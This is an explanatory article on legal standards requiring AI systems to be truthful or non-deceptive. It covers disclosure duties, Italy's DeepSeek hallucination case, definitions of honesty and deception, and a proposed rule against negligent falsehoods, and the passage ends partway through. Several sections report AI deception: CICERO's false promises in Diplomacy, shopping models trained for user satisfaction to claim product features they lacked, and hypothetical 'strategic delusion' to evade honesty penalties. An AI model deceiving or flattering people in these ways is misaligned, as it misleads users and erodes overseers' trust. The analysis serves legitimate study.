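# Legal standards requiring AI systems to be truthful or non-deceptive

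## Regulating what an AI system says rather than what its provider discloses

Legal standards of AI truthfulness are rules that make a company answerable for the statements its AI system produces. Much existing AI law instead imposes disclosure duties, which require the company to publish facts about the system, for instance that users are talking to a machine or that the machine makes mistakes. A company breaches an output duty when its system makes a false or deceptive statement, whatever the company disclosed beforehand. A conduct duty requires the company to take reasonable or effective measures against false statements, and the company can meet it even if some of them get through. An output duty may require truthfulness (statements match the world), honesty (statements match what the system believes, if it believes anything) or non-deception (statements do not leave people with false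 beliefs).

### How language models come to state falsehoods

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. To answer a question, it selects a probable word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to be helpful and make fewer mistakes. Pretraining rewards resemblance to the training text and does not check whether sentences are true. The model can therefore produce a plausible false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such a confident falsehood a hallucination.

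Language models are much more likely to produce some falsehoods than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why with a proof that uses the model as a classifier. Text counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassification. The model classifies spellings and country capitals well because they recur throughout the training text. Birthdays are harder because they follow no pattern and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a share that statisticians use to estimate how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly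 once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline to answer or say that it does not know, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. This can happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting the model to give any particular false answer. A developer can predict that there will be some false answers,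 and roughly on what kinds of question, without foreseeing each one, and law written for people does not easily fit this combination.

### What a disclosure duty does, and where it stops

A warning lets people decide whether to use a system and how far to trust it. It also costs little and requires no official to decide what is true. But a provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or offers it to users, does not know which future answers will be wrong, so it warns about all of them. A user who takes the warning seriously has to check every answer and loses much of the benefit of asking. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early and detailed proposal for truthfulness standards, argues that people who cannot tell true statements from false ones can only disbelieve the false ones by disbelieving the true ones too.

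A case in Italy shows how much a regulator can achieve by requiring disclosure. The Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), the country's competition authority, also enforces consumer law. On 2 April 2025 it opened a proceeding against two companies of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, alleging that they did not adequately tell users about hallucinations. The authority tried to notify DeepSeek that day, received no response, and published the notice in its bulletin that June. At the time, the line under the chat box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English even when the user wrote in Italian. While the case was open, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date each time.

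DeepSeek replied that no provider has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that it was already reducing them with better training data and with retrieval, a technique in which the model consults outside sources before answering. On 16 December 2025, AGCM (2025) accepted DeepSeek's commitments, made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised to display a permanent banner in Italian with a warning that answers may be inaccurate and should always be checked. The warning also appears on the registration page, and a shorter one appears in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The company had 90 days to carry out the measures and 120 days to report on them. Non-compliance carries a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million.

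In one commitment that went beyond disclosure, DeepSeek undertook to reduce hallucinations. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the text of its undertakings, lists the means: filtering training data, training on specially written questions and answers, penalising hallucinated responses, and prioritising authoritative sources in searches. It sets no error rate and no test for whether hallucinations have fallen, so the commitment is a conduct duty. The authority treated it as a welcome extra because it considered the warnings alone sufficient to meet its complaint. DeepSeek would not breach its commitments if its chatbot gave an Italian user a false answer beneath the correct warning.

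The authority has kept to this approach. It closed cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI on similar terms, again without finding an infringement, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). It opened a case in November 2026 against Use AI, a subscription service that gives access to several companies' models, partly over the service's information about hallucination risk, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*.

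DeepSeek's defence was right about current technology, but it omitted that a provider can find out more about the reliability of a particular answer than a general banner conveys. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, so the difficulty is reducing errors without losing useful answers. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. A law could require providers to pass on what such a check reveals, for example as a confidence score beside each answer. The law would also need some way to deal with misleading scores, and in doing so it would begin to regulate output.

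### How the law treats human falsehood

No general law forbids people to say false things. The law singles out certain falsehoods, and liability depends mainly on four elements: whether the statement was false, what the speaker knew or intended, whether anyone relied on it, and whether it did harm. The table gives the usual position in common-law countries, though details vary.

| | Falsity | State of mind | Reliance | Harm |
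|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (civil claim) | Yes | Speaker knew the statement was false or did not care, and meant the victim to act on it | Yes | Yes, normally financial loss |
| Perjury | Yes, under oath | Speaker did not believe the statement | No | No |
| Defamation | Yes, though in some countries the defendant has to prove truth | Varies, from no fault at all to knowledge of falsity | No, but a third person must receive the statement | Yes, to reputation; courts sometimes presume it |
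| False advertising | False or misleading | Usually none | A likely effect on consumers' decisions is often enough | Usually none if a regulator brings the case |

State of mind is the hardest element to establish when no person chose the words. Fraud and perjury depend on what the speaker knew, but it is unclear whether a language model knows anything in the relevant sense, and the engineers who trained it never saw the sentence in question. Evans and colleagues accept that existing law would still reach a person who deliberately made a system lie, and might reach one who carelessly failed to prevent it. But they expect the law to be less effective, because it would penalise people for words they did not directly choose. It is most difficult to apply to ordinary hallucinations, which nobody intended.

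A customer can still prove reliance by showing that she acted on a chatbot's answer. But if a banner above the answer warned users always to check, the provider can argue that it was unreasonable of her not to. A disclosure meant to protect users may therefore also protect the provider from their claims.

Harm is easy to identify when a false answer costs somebody money. It is much harder to identify in what Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call careless speech: plausible, confident output containing inaccuracies, whose damage to shared knowledge builds up over time. *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, a University of Oxford summary of their work, describes these harms as subtle and difficult to measure. There may be no single victim with a loss worth suing over. Evans and colleagues add that proving harm requires tracing events well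 beyond the statement, so checking only whether the statement was true will often be easier.

That leaves falsity, which does not depend on who or what produced the sentence. It is the natural basis for a duty covering outputs, but someone then has to decide what is true, which is much easier for a shop's opening hours than for a disputed medical question. False advertising law is already close to this model because it usually does not require intent, but it is limited to commerce. Under the Italian test, which DeepSeek's lawyers quoted in their filing, a practice must be apt to lead the average consumer into a commercial decision he would not otherwise have made. A missing warning can affect someone's choice to use a chatbot, while a false answer about medieval history mostly affects what he believes about the subject.

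### A statement, a system or a company's conduct

Any rule about what an AI system says has to place the duty on a company, since the system is not a legal person and has no money to pay a fine. That company may be the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which uses it in its own business. Evans and colleagues would divide responsibility according to whether a negligent falsehood came mainly from how the developer built the system or from the deployer's instructions. They would impose no sanction where the falsehood came from outside sources and the system could not have detected the error. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes a simpler approach. It tells businesses that deal with consumers that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone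 else designed or supplied it.

The remaining choice is whether the rule should govern what an AI system says or what its provider discloses. To see why this matters, suppose a shop gives customers 60 days to return goods. A woman who bought a £120 coat 40 days ago asks the shop's chatbot whether she can still return it. The chatbot tells her the limit is 30 days, so she keeps a coat she does not want.

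If the rule applies to each individual statement, the shop has broken it, even though the chatbot answered the previous thousand customers correctly. The transcript and the shop's own terms are enough to prove the breach. Judging a challenged statement after deployment in this way is called adjudication. It gives the woman a remedy only if the shop kept a record of the conversation and she learns she was misinformed, and many customers in her position would never find out.

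A rule can instead apply to the system as a whole. Suppose the law requires a chatbot to answer at least 99% of a set of refund questions correctly before a shop may use it, and this chatbot answers 994 out of 1,000 correctly. It passes, so the answer about the coat does not break the rule. Testing a system this way before deployment is called certification. It protects customers who would never have complained, and it gives developers a target. But if the shop handles 200,000 refund questions a month and the error rate holds, 1,200 customers a month get a wrong answer from a lawful system. The test result also means little if the shop has changed the system since. According to Evans and colleagues, one of the main institutional problems with certification is making sure that the certified system is the one in use.

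If the rule binds the company's conduct, the first question is what the shop did. If it gave the chatbot the current returns policy, tested it, had staff read a sample of conversations each week and corrected the error the day they noticed it, the shop has met its duty, even though the woman is still left with the coat. A shop that did none of this would be in breach even if its chatbot had, by luck, never misstated the policy. A conduct duty is the easiest kind for a company to plan for, and authorities don't have to rule on the truth of individual answers, but customers are guaranteed only that the company tried to prevent errors.

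Actual rules often mix these. The CMA guidance covers conduct, saying that businesses should train and test their AI agents, monitor them and fix problems quickly. It also says that agents must answer accurately when customers ask about prices, products and rights, and that the business is responsible if an agent does something illegal. On that reading, the shop's weekly checks help it comply with the law but would not necessarily excuse the answer about the coat. A banner saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would protect the shop even less, since under the guidance the answer itself should be accurate.

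## How truthfulness, accuracy, honesty and non-deception differ

The chatbot's answer about the coat was untruthful because the real limit was 60 days. Whether it was also dishonest or deceptive depends on why the chatbot gave it. If the chatbot took the 30-day figure from an old web page, it stated what it believed, so far as it believes anything. If it had the right figure but gave the wrong one because that reduces returns, it was dishonest and probably deceptive. The customer keeps an unwanted coat either way, but a law against dishonesty requires different evidence from a law against falsehood.

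### Truth, accuracy and belief

Evans and colleagues define three properties of an AI system, each with a formula. In the formulas, ∀S means "for every statement S" and ⇒ means "implies".

- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)). Everything the system states is true.
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)). The system believes everything it states.
- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S)). Everything the system believes is true.

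A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, because it believes everything it states and everything it believes is true. An honest system with bad information will still state falsehoods. A truthful system could in principle be dishonest, if it stated something true that it disbelieved. Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest anyway, presumably because no system could avoid every falsehood by luck.

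Each formula covers all of a system's statements or beliefs, so a single falsehood makes the system untruthful in the strict sense. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They keep the strict sense for honesty because they think developers may be able to build a completely honest system. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three formulas.

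Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that match an accepted reference answer. It can differ from truthfulness because the reference answer may be wrong. If a shop changes its time limit for returns and nobody updates the test, a chatbot that gives the new limit is marked wrong. Refusals also lower accuracy without making a system less truthful, as GPT-5-mini's did on SimpleQA.

People usually expect a truthful adviser to do more than avoid false statements. Evans and colleagues call this fuller ideal broad truthfulness. A broadly truthful system does not lie, and it does not use true statements to mislead people. It is clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. It is also well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements it calls 90% likely turn out to be true. Narrow truthfulness only requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods. It disregards the reason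 for a statement and its effect on any listener, and it almost never requires the system to reveal anything.

Evans and colleagues recommend narrow truthfulness as the legal target because broad truthfulness is too vague for developers to know what it requires or for others to recognise a breach. Their partial remedy for misleading truths, which they call truthfulness amplification, is to let users ask the system whether a knowledgeable third party would find its answers misleading. A system that has been misleading must then admit it, refuse to answer, or break the narrow rule by stating a falsehood. This only helps users who are suspicious enough to ask.

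### Three accounts of deception

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Lying is traditionally defined as stating something you believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it is true or nobody believes it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied but has not deceived the guards about the hiding place.

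People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter. Silence can deceive too, and some philosophers also count it as deception to cause a person to keep a false belief that she would otherwise have given up.

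Many philosophers, though not all, hold that deception must be intentional, which makes the concept difficult to apply to a machine. The philosopher Thomas Carson's version is slightly easier to apply, because the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. Suppose a man has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades a friend that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. A language model that makes up an answer is in a similar position, but Carson still requires that the deceiver intend to produce the belief.

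*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without requiring anyone to establish a system's beliefs or intentions. Under its definition, deception is systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. The main example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Meta trained CICERO to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. In the game records, Park and colleagues found that CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. After a ten-minute outage, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The false promise to England fits the definition, whatever CICERO believed, because it was part of a pattern that helped CICERO win.

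This functional account is hard to limit. Park and colleagues say that a chatbot's ordinary confabulations are not in themselves deception, but they count false beliefs that arise because a system imitates human text. All language models learn by imitating text, so almost any recurring falsehood might qualify. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), uses a narrower definition that covers only false beliefs a system induces to secure outcomes that benefit itself. That would exclude plain imitation, but applying it would require deciding what benefits a chatbot.

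US consumer law avoids the question of what a system wants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive commercial practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
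- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choices about a product or service.

The test, which the FTC (2016) later repeated, requires neither intent to deceive nor actual deception, though if a seller meant to imply a claim, the agency infers that the claim was material. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, but a bakery is not liable to the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

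The FTC looks at the overall impression a statement gives, so a statement can be deceptive even if every word is accurate. Omitting a fact is deceptive if the fact was necessary to prevent a false impression, but sellers do not have to disclose every useful fact. Fine print and standard disclaimers may fail to correct a misleading message. The agency also treats an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it, because such claims normally imply that the advertiser has one.

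The three accounts can give different results for the false answer about the coat. On the intentional account, the chatbot deceived the customer only if it meant her to believe something false. On the functional account, the answer must belong to a pattern that serves some other end, such as fewer returns. Under the consumer-law test, one answer can be enough, because a reasonable shopper would believe it and it affects whether she returns the coat. The company is then responsible even if nobody there wanted the chatbot to give that answer.

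### Speech indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. Bullshit can therefore be true, and it differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) explains that Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater threat than lying because it undermines the value of truth in discourse. The *Primer* argues that "bullshit" describes language models better than "hallucination", since only a person who checks a model's sentences afterwards can tell which are true.

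*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, makes the model indifferent to truth by design. According to the paper, the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth. This goes too far, since raters can mark down a falsehood they notice. Experiments are needed to measure how much such training weakens a model's tendency to tell the truth.

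*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure a model's indifference to truth. Its Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index is 1 when the model's claims have no linear relation to its beliefs, and 0 when they follow its beliefs perfectly. A model that always asserts what it disbelieves also scores 0, because its correlation is −1 and the index ignores the sign.

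The researchers used two small Llama models as shopping assistants in 3,600 scenarios. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the model's information said that the cheapest product had it, said that it lacked it, or left the matter open. They compared each model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

| What the model's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
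|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. They measure belief roughly, by the probability the model assigns to its answer to a multiple-choice question. The model's claims also remained weakly associated with the facts, so it did not become completely indifferent to the truth. The result is good evidence about small models under one kind of training, but weaker evidence about larger models whose developers also train them for accuracy.

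The training also raised the average loss to shoppers associated with a palter from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, making paltering the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading speech they studied. These figures are approximate because an AI model labelled the answers, and human raters often disagreed with each other about such labels. Liang and colleagues class paltering as bullshit, which is debatable because someone who misleads with carefully chosen truths pays close attention to what is true. A rule against false statements would not stop paltering, however it is classed.

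### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to a clothes shop's chatbot. It assumes the chatbot can have beliefs and intentions, because otherwise the entries for honesty and intentional deception would be meaningless.

| Case | Truthful? | Accurate? | Honest? | Deceptive (intentional account)? | Deceptive (functional account)? | Deceptive (consumer law)? | Bullshit? |
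|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: it takes the wrong returns limit from an old web page | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Misleading truth: it says a coat passed a rain test, but not that it failed three others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it meant to mislead | Yes, if this is a pattern that raises sales | Yes | Disputed |
| Flattery: it agrees with a shopper that suede is waterproof, because users like agreement | No | No | Only if it believes this | Yes, if it meant to mislead | Yes, if it regularly does this | Yes | Yes |
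| Lucky truth: it says a coat is in stock, against its own records, and a delivery has just arrived | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Possibly, since it had no basis for the claim | No |
| Omission: it gives a sale price but not the fact that sale items are non-returnable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it meant to mislead | Yes, if this is a pattern that raises sales | Yes, if shoppers would expect to be able to return it | No |
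| Fiction: it tells a child a story about a talking coat | Yes, if it says that this is a story | No reference answer | Yes, if it says that this is a story | No | No | No | No |
| White lie: it tells a shopper who missed a sale that her size had sold out anyway | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it regularly comforts people this way | Probably not, if no purchase depends on it | No |
| Refusal: it will not reveal another customer's address | Yes | No, on a test that requires an answer | Yes | No | No | No | No |

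The misleading truth about the rain test shows that a truthful system can deceive. A false statement also need not mislead anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home". If both understand this as a polite way of saying that she does not want to see him, the visitor has learned something true from a false sentence. A law requiring either truthfulness or non-deception therefore does not ensure the other.

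Ordinary hallucinations most resemble honest mistakes. The intentional account does not cover them, and the functional account covers them only if they form part of a pattern that serves another end. The consumer-law test covers only those material to consumers, while a truthfulness rule could also cover the rest.

### The argument for regulating truthfulness instead of honesty

Honesty seems the fairer standard, since people do not usually blame one another for honest mistakes. Evans and colleagues nevertheless argue that a legal standard should rest mainly on truthfulness. To keep the standard fair, they would penalise only falsehoods that an AI system could feasibly have recognised. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

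1. A standard works only if someone can check whether a system meets it.
2. To check honesty, evaluators must find out what the system believes, and they have no reliable way to do this for AI systems in general.
3. Even if they could, a system that gains from stating a falsehood could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe the falsehood.
4. To check truthfulness, evaluators need only compare the statement with the world.
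5. The standard should therefore rest on truthfulness, and evidence of honesty can support it.

Identifying an AI system's beliefs is difficult partly for philosophical reasons. Park and colleagues describe theories on which a system has beliefs if they help to explain its behaviour, and stricter theories that also require the right kind of internal representations. Whether CICERO believed its own promises may depend on which theory is correct. A developer could also exploit this difficulty by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. Regulators could certify only systems that evaluators can interpret, but Evans and colleagues expect that to be expensive and to restrict what developers can build.

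Honesty is also difficult to assess when it is unclear whose beliefs count. Evans and colleagues compare a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. She is honest, but the company has arguably lied. Similarly, an AI system made of many connected parts could produce a falsehood without any part stating something it disbelieves. Under a truthfulness rule, evaluators can judge the output without deciding which part was responsible.

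Evans and colleagues use the term "strategic delusion" for the danger that an AI system is rewarded for holding false beliefs. Suppose a developer trains a sales chatbot by rewarding it for sales and penalizing it for saying things it believes are false. The chatbot loses a sale if it says that a coat is not waterproof, and it is penalized if it lies. But if it comes to believe that the coat is waterproof, it gets the reward and avoids the penalty. The developer might not intend this, or might deliberately give the chatbot false beliefs that operate only when it talks to customers.

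Liang and colleagues' findings seem to count against this prediction, because their models learned to make false claims without coming to believe them to the same extent. But the training did not penalise dishonesty, so it gave the models no incentive to change their beliefs. A proper test would add that penalty and measure whether the beliefs changed. Until someone runs that test, strategic delusion is a plausible risk that has not been observed. The difficulty of identifying beliefs supports much of the argument even without strategic delusion.

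Evaluators are least able to compare a system's statements with the world when the system knows more than they do. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that penalising claims evaluators cannot verify would deprive users of the system's superior knowledge, while accepting those claims would let the system lie freely. They wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts, given enough time and money, would outperform AI on almost all questions, but that assumption is less safe now.

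People can sometimes check a system that knows more than they do, because confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. They can test a chess program's move by playing out the game, and scientists can test a predicted protein structure in a laboratory. For claims that nobody can check directly, Evans and colleagues suggest verifying that developers used training methods known to produce truthful systems, or using trusted AI systems to judge others. They admit that a system trained to be truthful on questions people can check might not be truthful on other questions. Evaluators would then have to examine the system or its training as well as its statements, and truthfulness would lose much of its practical advantage over honesty.

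A similar problem arises when a system makes statements about itself. If a chatbot says it does not know the answer, whether that is true depends on what the chatbot knows, so evaluators need the same evidence to judge whether the statement is true as to judge whether it is honest. Evans and colleagues accept that evaluators may have only indirect evidence, such as whether the system's other behaviour fits what it says about itself.

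The argument for truthfulness is therefore strong for facts that outsiders can look up, such as returns policies and published prices, but much weaker for claims at the edge of human knowledge and for a system's statements about itself. Honesty would be especially valuable in those cases if evaluators could measure it. Park and colleagues describe early attempts to measure it by reading a model's internal representations.

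### Fiction, white lies and secrets

A rule against all false statements would ban some useful ones. Evans and colleagues distinguish falsehoods that remain useful when the listener recognises them from falsehoods that work only if the listener does not. Fiction and many of the simplified explanations that teachers give to children are of the first kind. A system can introduce these with a caveat, for example by saying it is about to tell a story. The caveat changes what the later sentences claim, so they no longer count as falsehoods. Its scope must be limited, so a system that told a story on Monday cannot normally use the same caveat to excuse a false answer the following week.

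For the same reason, a permanent banner saying that answers may be wrong should not count as a caveat of this kind. Users cannot tell from it which sentences are fiction and which are meant as fact. If the banner excused everything beneath it, the truthfulness rule would have no effect.

A caveat defeats the purpose of a white lie or of a falsehood that protects a secret. The system can instead refuse to answer, which Evans and colleagues call glomarisation, but it has to refuse consistently. Suppose an assistant that is asked whether its user is seriously ill says "no" when he isn't, but "I can't discuss that" when he is. An employer who knows this can infer the illness from the refusal. If the assistant declines all questions about its user's health, the refusal reveals nothing. It should not say "I don't know" when it does know, because that would be false. Social norms could help by discouraging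 employers from asking, and the law could forbid certain questions altogether.

Refusing to answer works less well as an alternative to white lies. Someone who asks whether her new haircut looks good will probably take a refusal to comment as a no. The chatbot could mention something it likes about the haircut, but a true compliment that leaves out its overall opinion may be a palter. A truthfulness rule would permit this, but a rule against deception might not. Under either rule, people would lose some of the comfort they get from white lies.

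For the remaining cases, Evans and colleagues would allow tightly controlled exceptions. Police might use an untruthful system in undercover work if a court authorised it. Lawmakers could write such exceptions into the rule from the start, or begin with none and add them slowly as evidence of their benefits grew. Evans and colleagues also suggest that systems should be truthful about the general circumstances in which they may state falsehoods. An undercover system could then deceive a suspect under a court order, but the public would know that courts can issue such orders.

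## The proposed standard against negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard is narrower than a ban on all false statements, which would punish companies for errors that no current technology could have caught. When someone challenges a statement, evaluators have to judge first its likelihood of being false and then whether an AI system could have noticed.

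### From false to negligently false

Evaluators often cannot tell for certain whether a statement is false. Evans and colleagues therefore replace "false" with "unacceptably likely to be false" and call such a statement a suspected falsehood. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the subject and on how confident the system sounds. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that her parcel "will arrive on Friday" when the chance is 60%, the statement is more likely true than false. It may still be unacceptable because it sounds certain, whereas "It will probably arrive on Friday" would be acceptable.

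Evans and colleagues would penalise a suspected falsehood only if it was negligent, since the system may have had no way of knowing better. All the information available to it may have been misleading, or current AI may not understand the subject well enough to see the mistake. Evaluators would consider what information the system had or could easily have found, how well current AI understands the subject, and what standard of evidence suits the field. A broken promise about the system's own future behaviour would normally count as negligent unless something unexpected made the promise much harder to keep.

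In ordinary law, people are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. Under this standard, whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what AI systems can recognise, not on how hard the provider tried. A provider that tested its chatbot thoroughly is still in breach if the chatbot states a falsehood that most systems would have caught, while a careless provider is not in breach if no current system could have caught it. The standard is therefore an output duty limited to avoidable errors. A company's conduct matters only if, as developer or owner, it should reasonably have given the system some information and did not. The company is then plausibly as responsible as if the system had made the false statement knowingly.

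### Why motive and harm do not count

Evans and colleagues worry most about what they call AI lies, meaning false statements that a system selects because they benefit the speaker, with little or no regard for truth. Such statements can arise without anyone intending them, so a rule against lies alone would be hard to enforce, though it would seem fairer. Suppose a company trains a system to write headlines by rewarding it for each click. If false headlines attract more clicks, the system learns to write them, even if the company never considered this possibility and the system barely distinguishes truth from falsehood. An investigator who looked for a motive might find none, and a company that did have one could claim the falsehoods were an accident. A rule against all avoidable falsehoods covers these cases because it requires every system to make some minimum effort to be accurate.

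Evans and colleagues leave out harm because it is usually harder to prove than falsity. But ignoring harm makes penalties difficult to set. A fine large enough to deter a false statement that earns a company millions would be ruinous for an equally false one that earns nothing. Evans and colleagues would allow different standards in different fields, so that a system giving legal information has to be more reliable than one recommending television programmes. This helps only partly, because trivial and serious errors occur within the same field. They accept that later versions of the standard might take harm and motive into account.

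### Why the standard is stricter for machines than for people

Few people would accept a law that penalised them for every statement experts thought probably false. Evans and colleagues argue that AI systems need such a rule more than people do, because much of what discourages human lying works less well on machines. A person known to be a liar loses friends and reputation, but an AI system need not care about its social standing, and the person who deployed it may be anonymous. Spreading lies on a large scale also usually requires helpers, any of whom might expose the scheme, but an AI system can do the work without them.

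They also argue that a strict rule is less burdensome when it applies to machines. A company can record everything its system says and produce the record if someone challenges a statement, whereas recording all of a person's conversations would be intolerable. Developers might build systems that cannot lie even when their owners tell them to. People's interest in being able to lie, for example to protect their privacy, also matters more than any similar interest of an AI system.

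A further argument is that AI systems may eventually avoid falsehoods more consistently than people can. In some fields, they are still far from reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 current models without internet access. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on questions that required a written answer. A standard that required near-perfect answers on Colombian law would currently rule out these models unless they declined most questions.

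### How evaluators would decide what is false

Evans and colleagues use the term "ground truth process" for the procedure that decides whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators first have to work out what the statement claims. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Evaluators could score each meaning for accuracy between 0 and 1, then weight each score by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. In an invented case where 90% of listeners would think of height and 10% of volume, the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Evaluators would split a long answer into separate claims and judge each in the context of those before it.

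The evaluators then investigate the facts, using all the information available by then, including any that emerged after the system made the statement. They might be a small group of experts, a large group of volunteers like Wikipedia's editors, or AI systems working with people. Another possibility is a prediction market, in which people bet on an outcome and the price indicates how likely they think it is. Evans and colleagues want the company to be able to present evidence for its system's statement. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reasons in at least some cases, and to treat many decisions as provisional, so that they could cancel a penalty if the statement later turned out to be true.

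Fully investigating every suspicious statement would be far too expensive. Cheap software could do a first check, with more thorough checks for uncertain cases. A panel of specialists, or a jury of ordinary people with time to study the subject, would investigate a few statements in depth. Developers would train the software to predict the conclusions of these investigations.

### Disputed questions and caveats

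Some uncertain questions have a reasonable numerical answer. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Oxford on a given day next year, but weather records provide a good estimate of the probability, and evaluators can compare a system's forecast with that estimate. Claims about the effect of minimum wages on unemployment are harder to evaluate, because well-informed people confidently disagree without making an obvious mistake.

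Evans and colleagues suggest judging such statements by how confidently they are made. A system would be negligent if it flatly said that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. It could instead say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently. It could also say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues want to allow unusual views because the accepted view is sometimes wrong.

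A claim can be very confident even when it gives a probability. For example, a system that claims to have considered all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist implies that the listener has little reason to look elsewhere. Evaluators could judge the claim negligent whether they thought 72% was too high or too low.

Companies might respond by adding caveats to every sentence, much as they already write long terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect users to find this irritating and to prefer systems that use caveats only where they are needed. Such market pressure is plausible for a product that people use every day, but it doesn't address the problem that a caveat can itself mislead. When a system known for its medical knowledge says it is unsure whether a common drug is safe, a patient may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the drug. If the system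 had good evidence that the drug was safe, its caution has given the patient a false belief. The standard would still permit the statement, because under it, expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood.

### Two tests of negligence

Once evaluators have decided that a statement is probably false, they need a way to tell whether an AI system could have recognised this. Evans and colleagues propose two methods.

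The simpler method is to put other AI systems in the same situation. In the paper's example, an AI system that sells hats says that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, but they block only UVB, one type of ultraviolet light. Evaluators give other sales systems the same information and ask them about the hats. If almost all of them give significantly more truthful answers, the original statement was negligent. "I don't know" counts as a more truthful answer.

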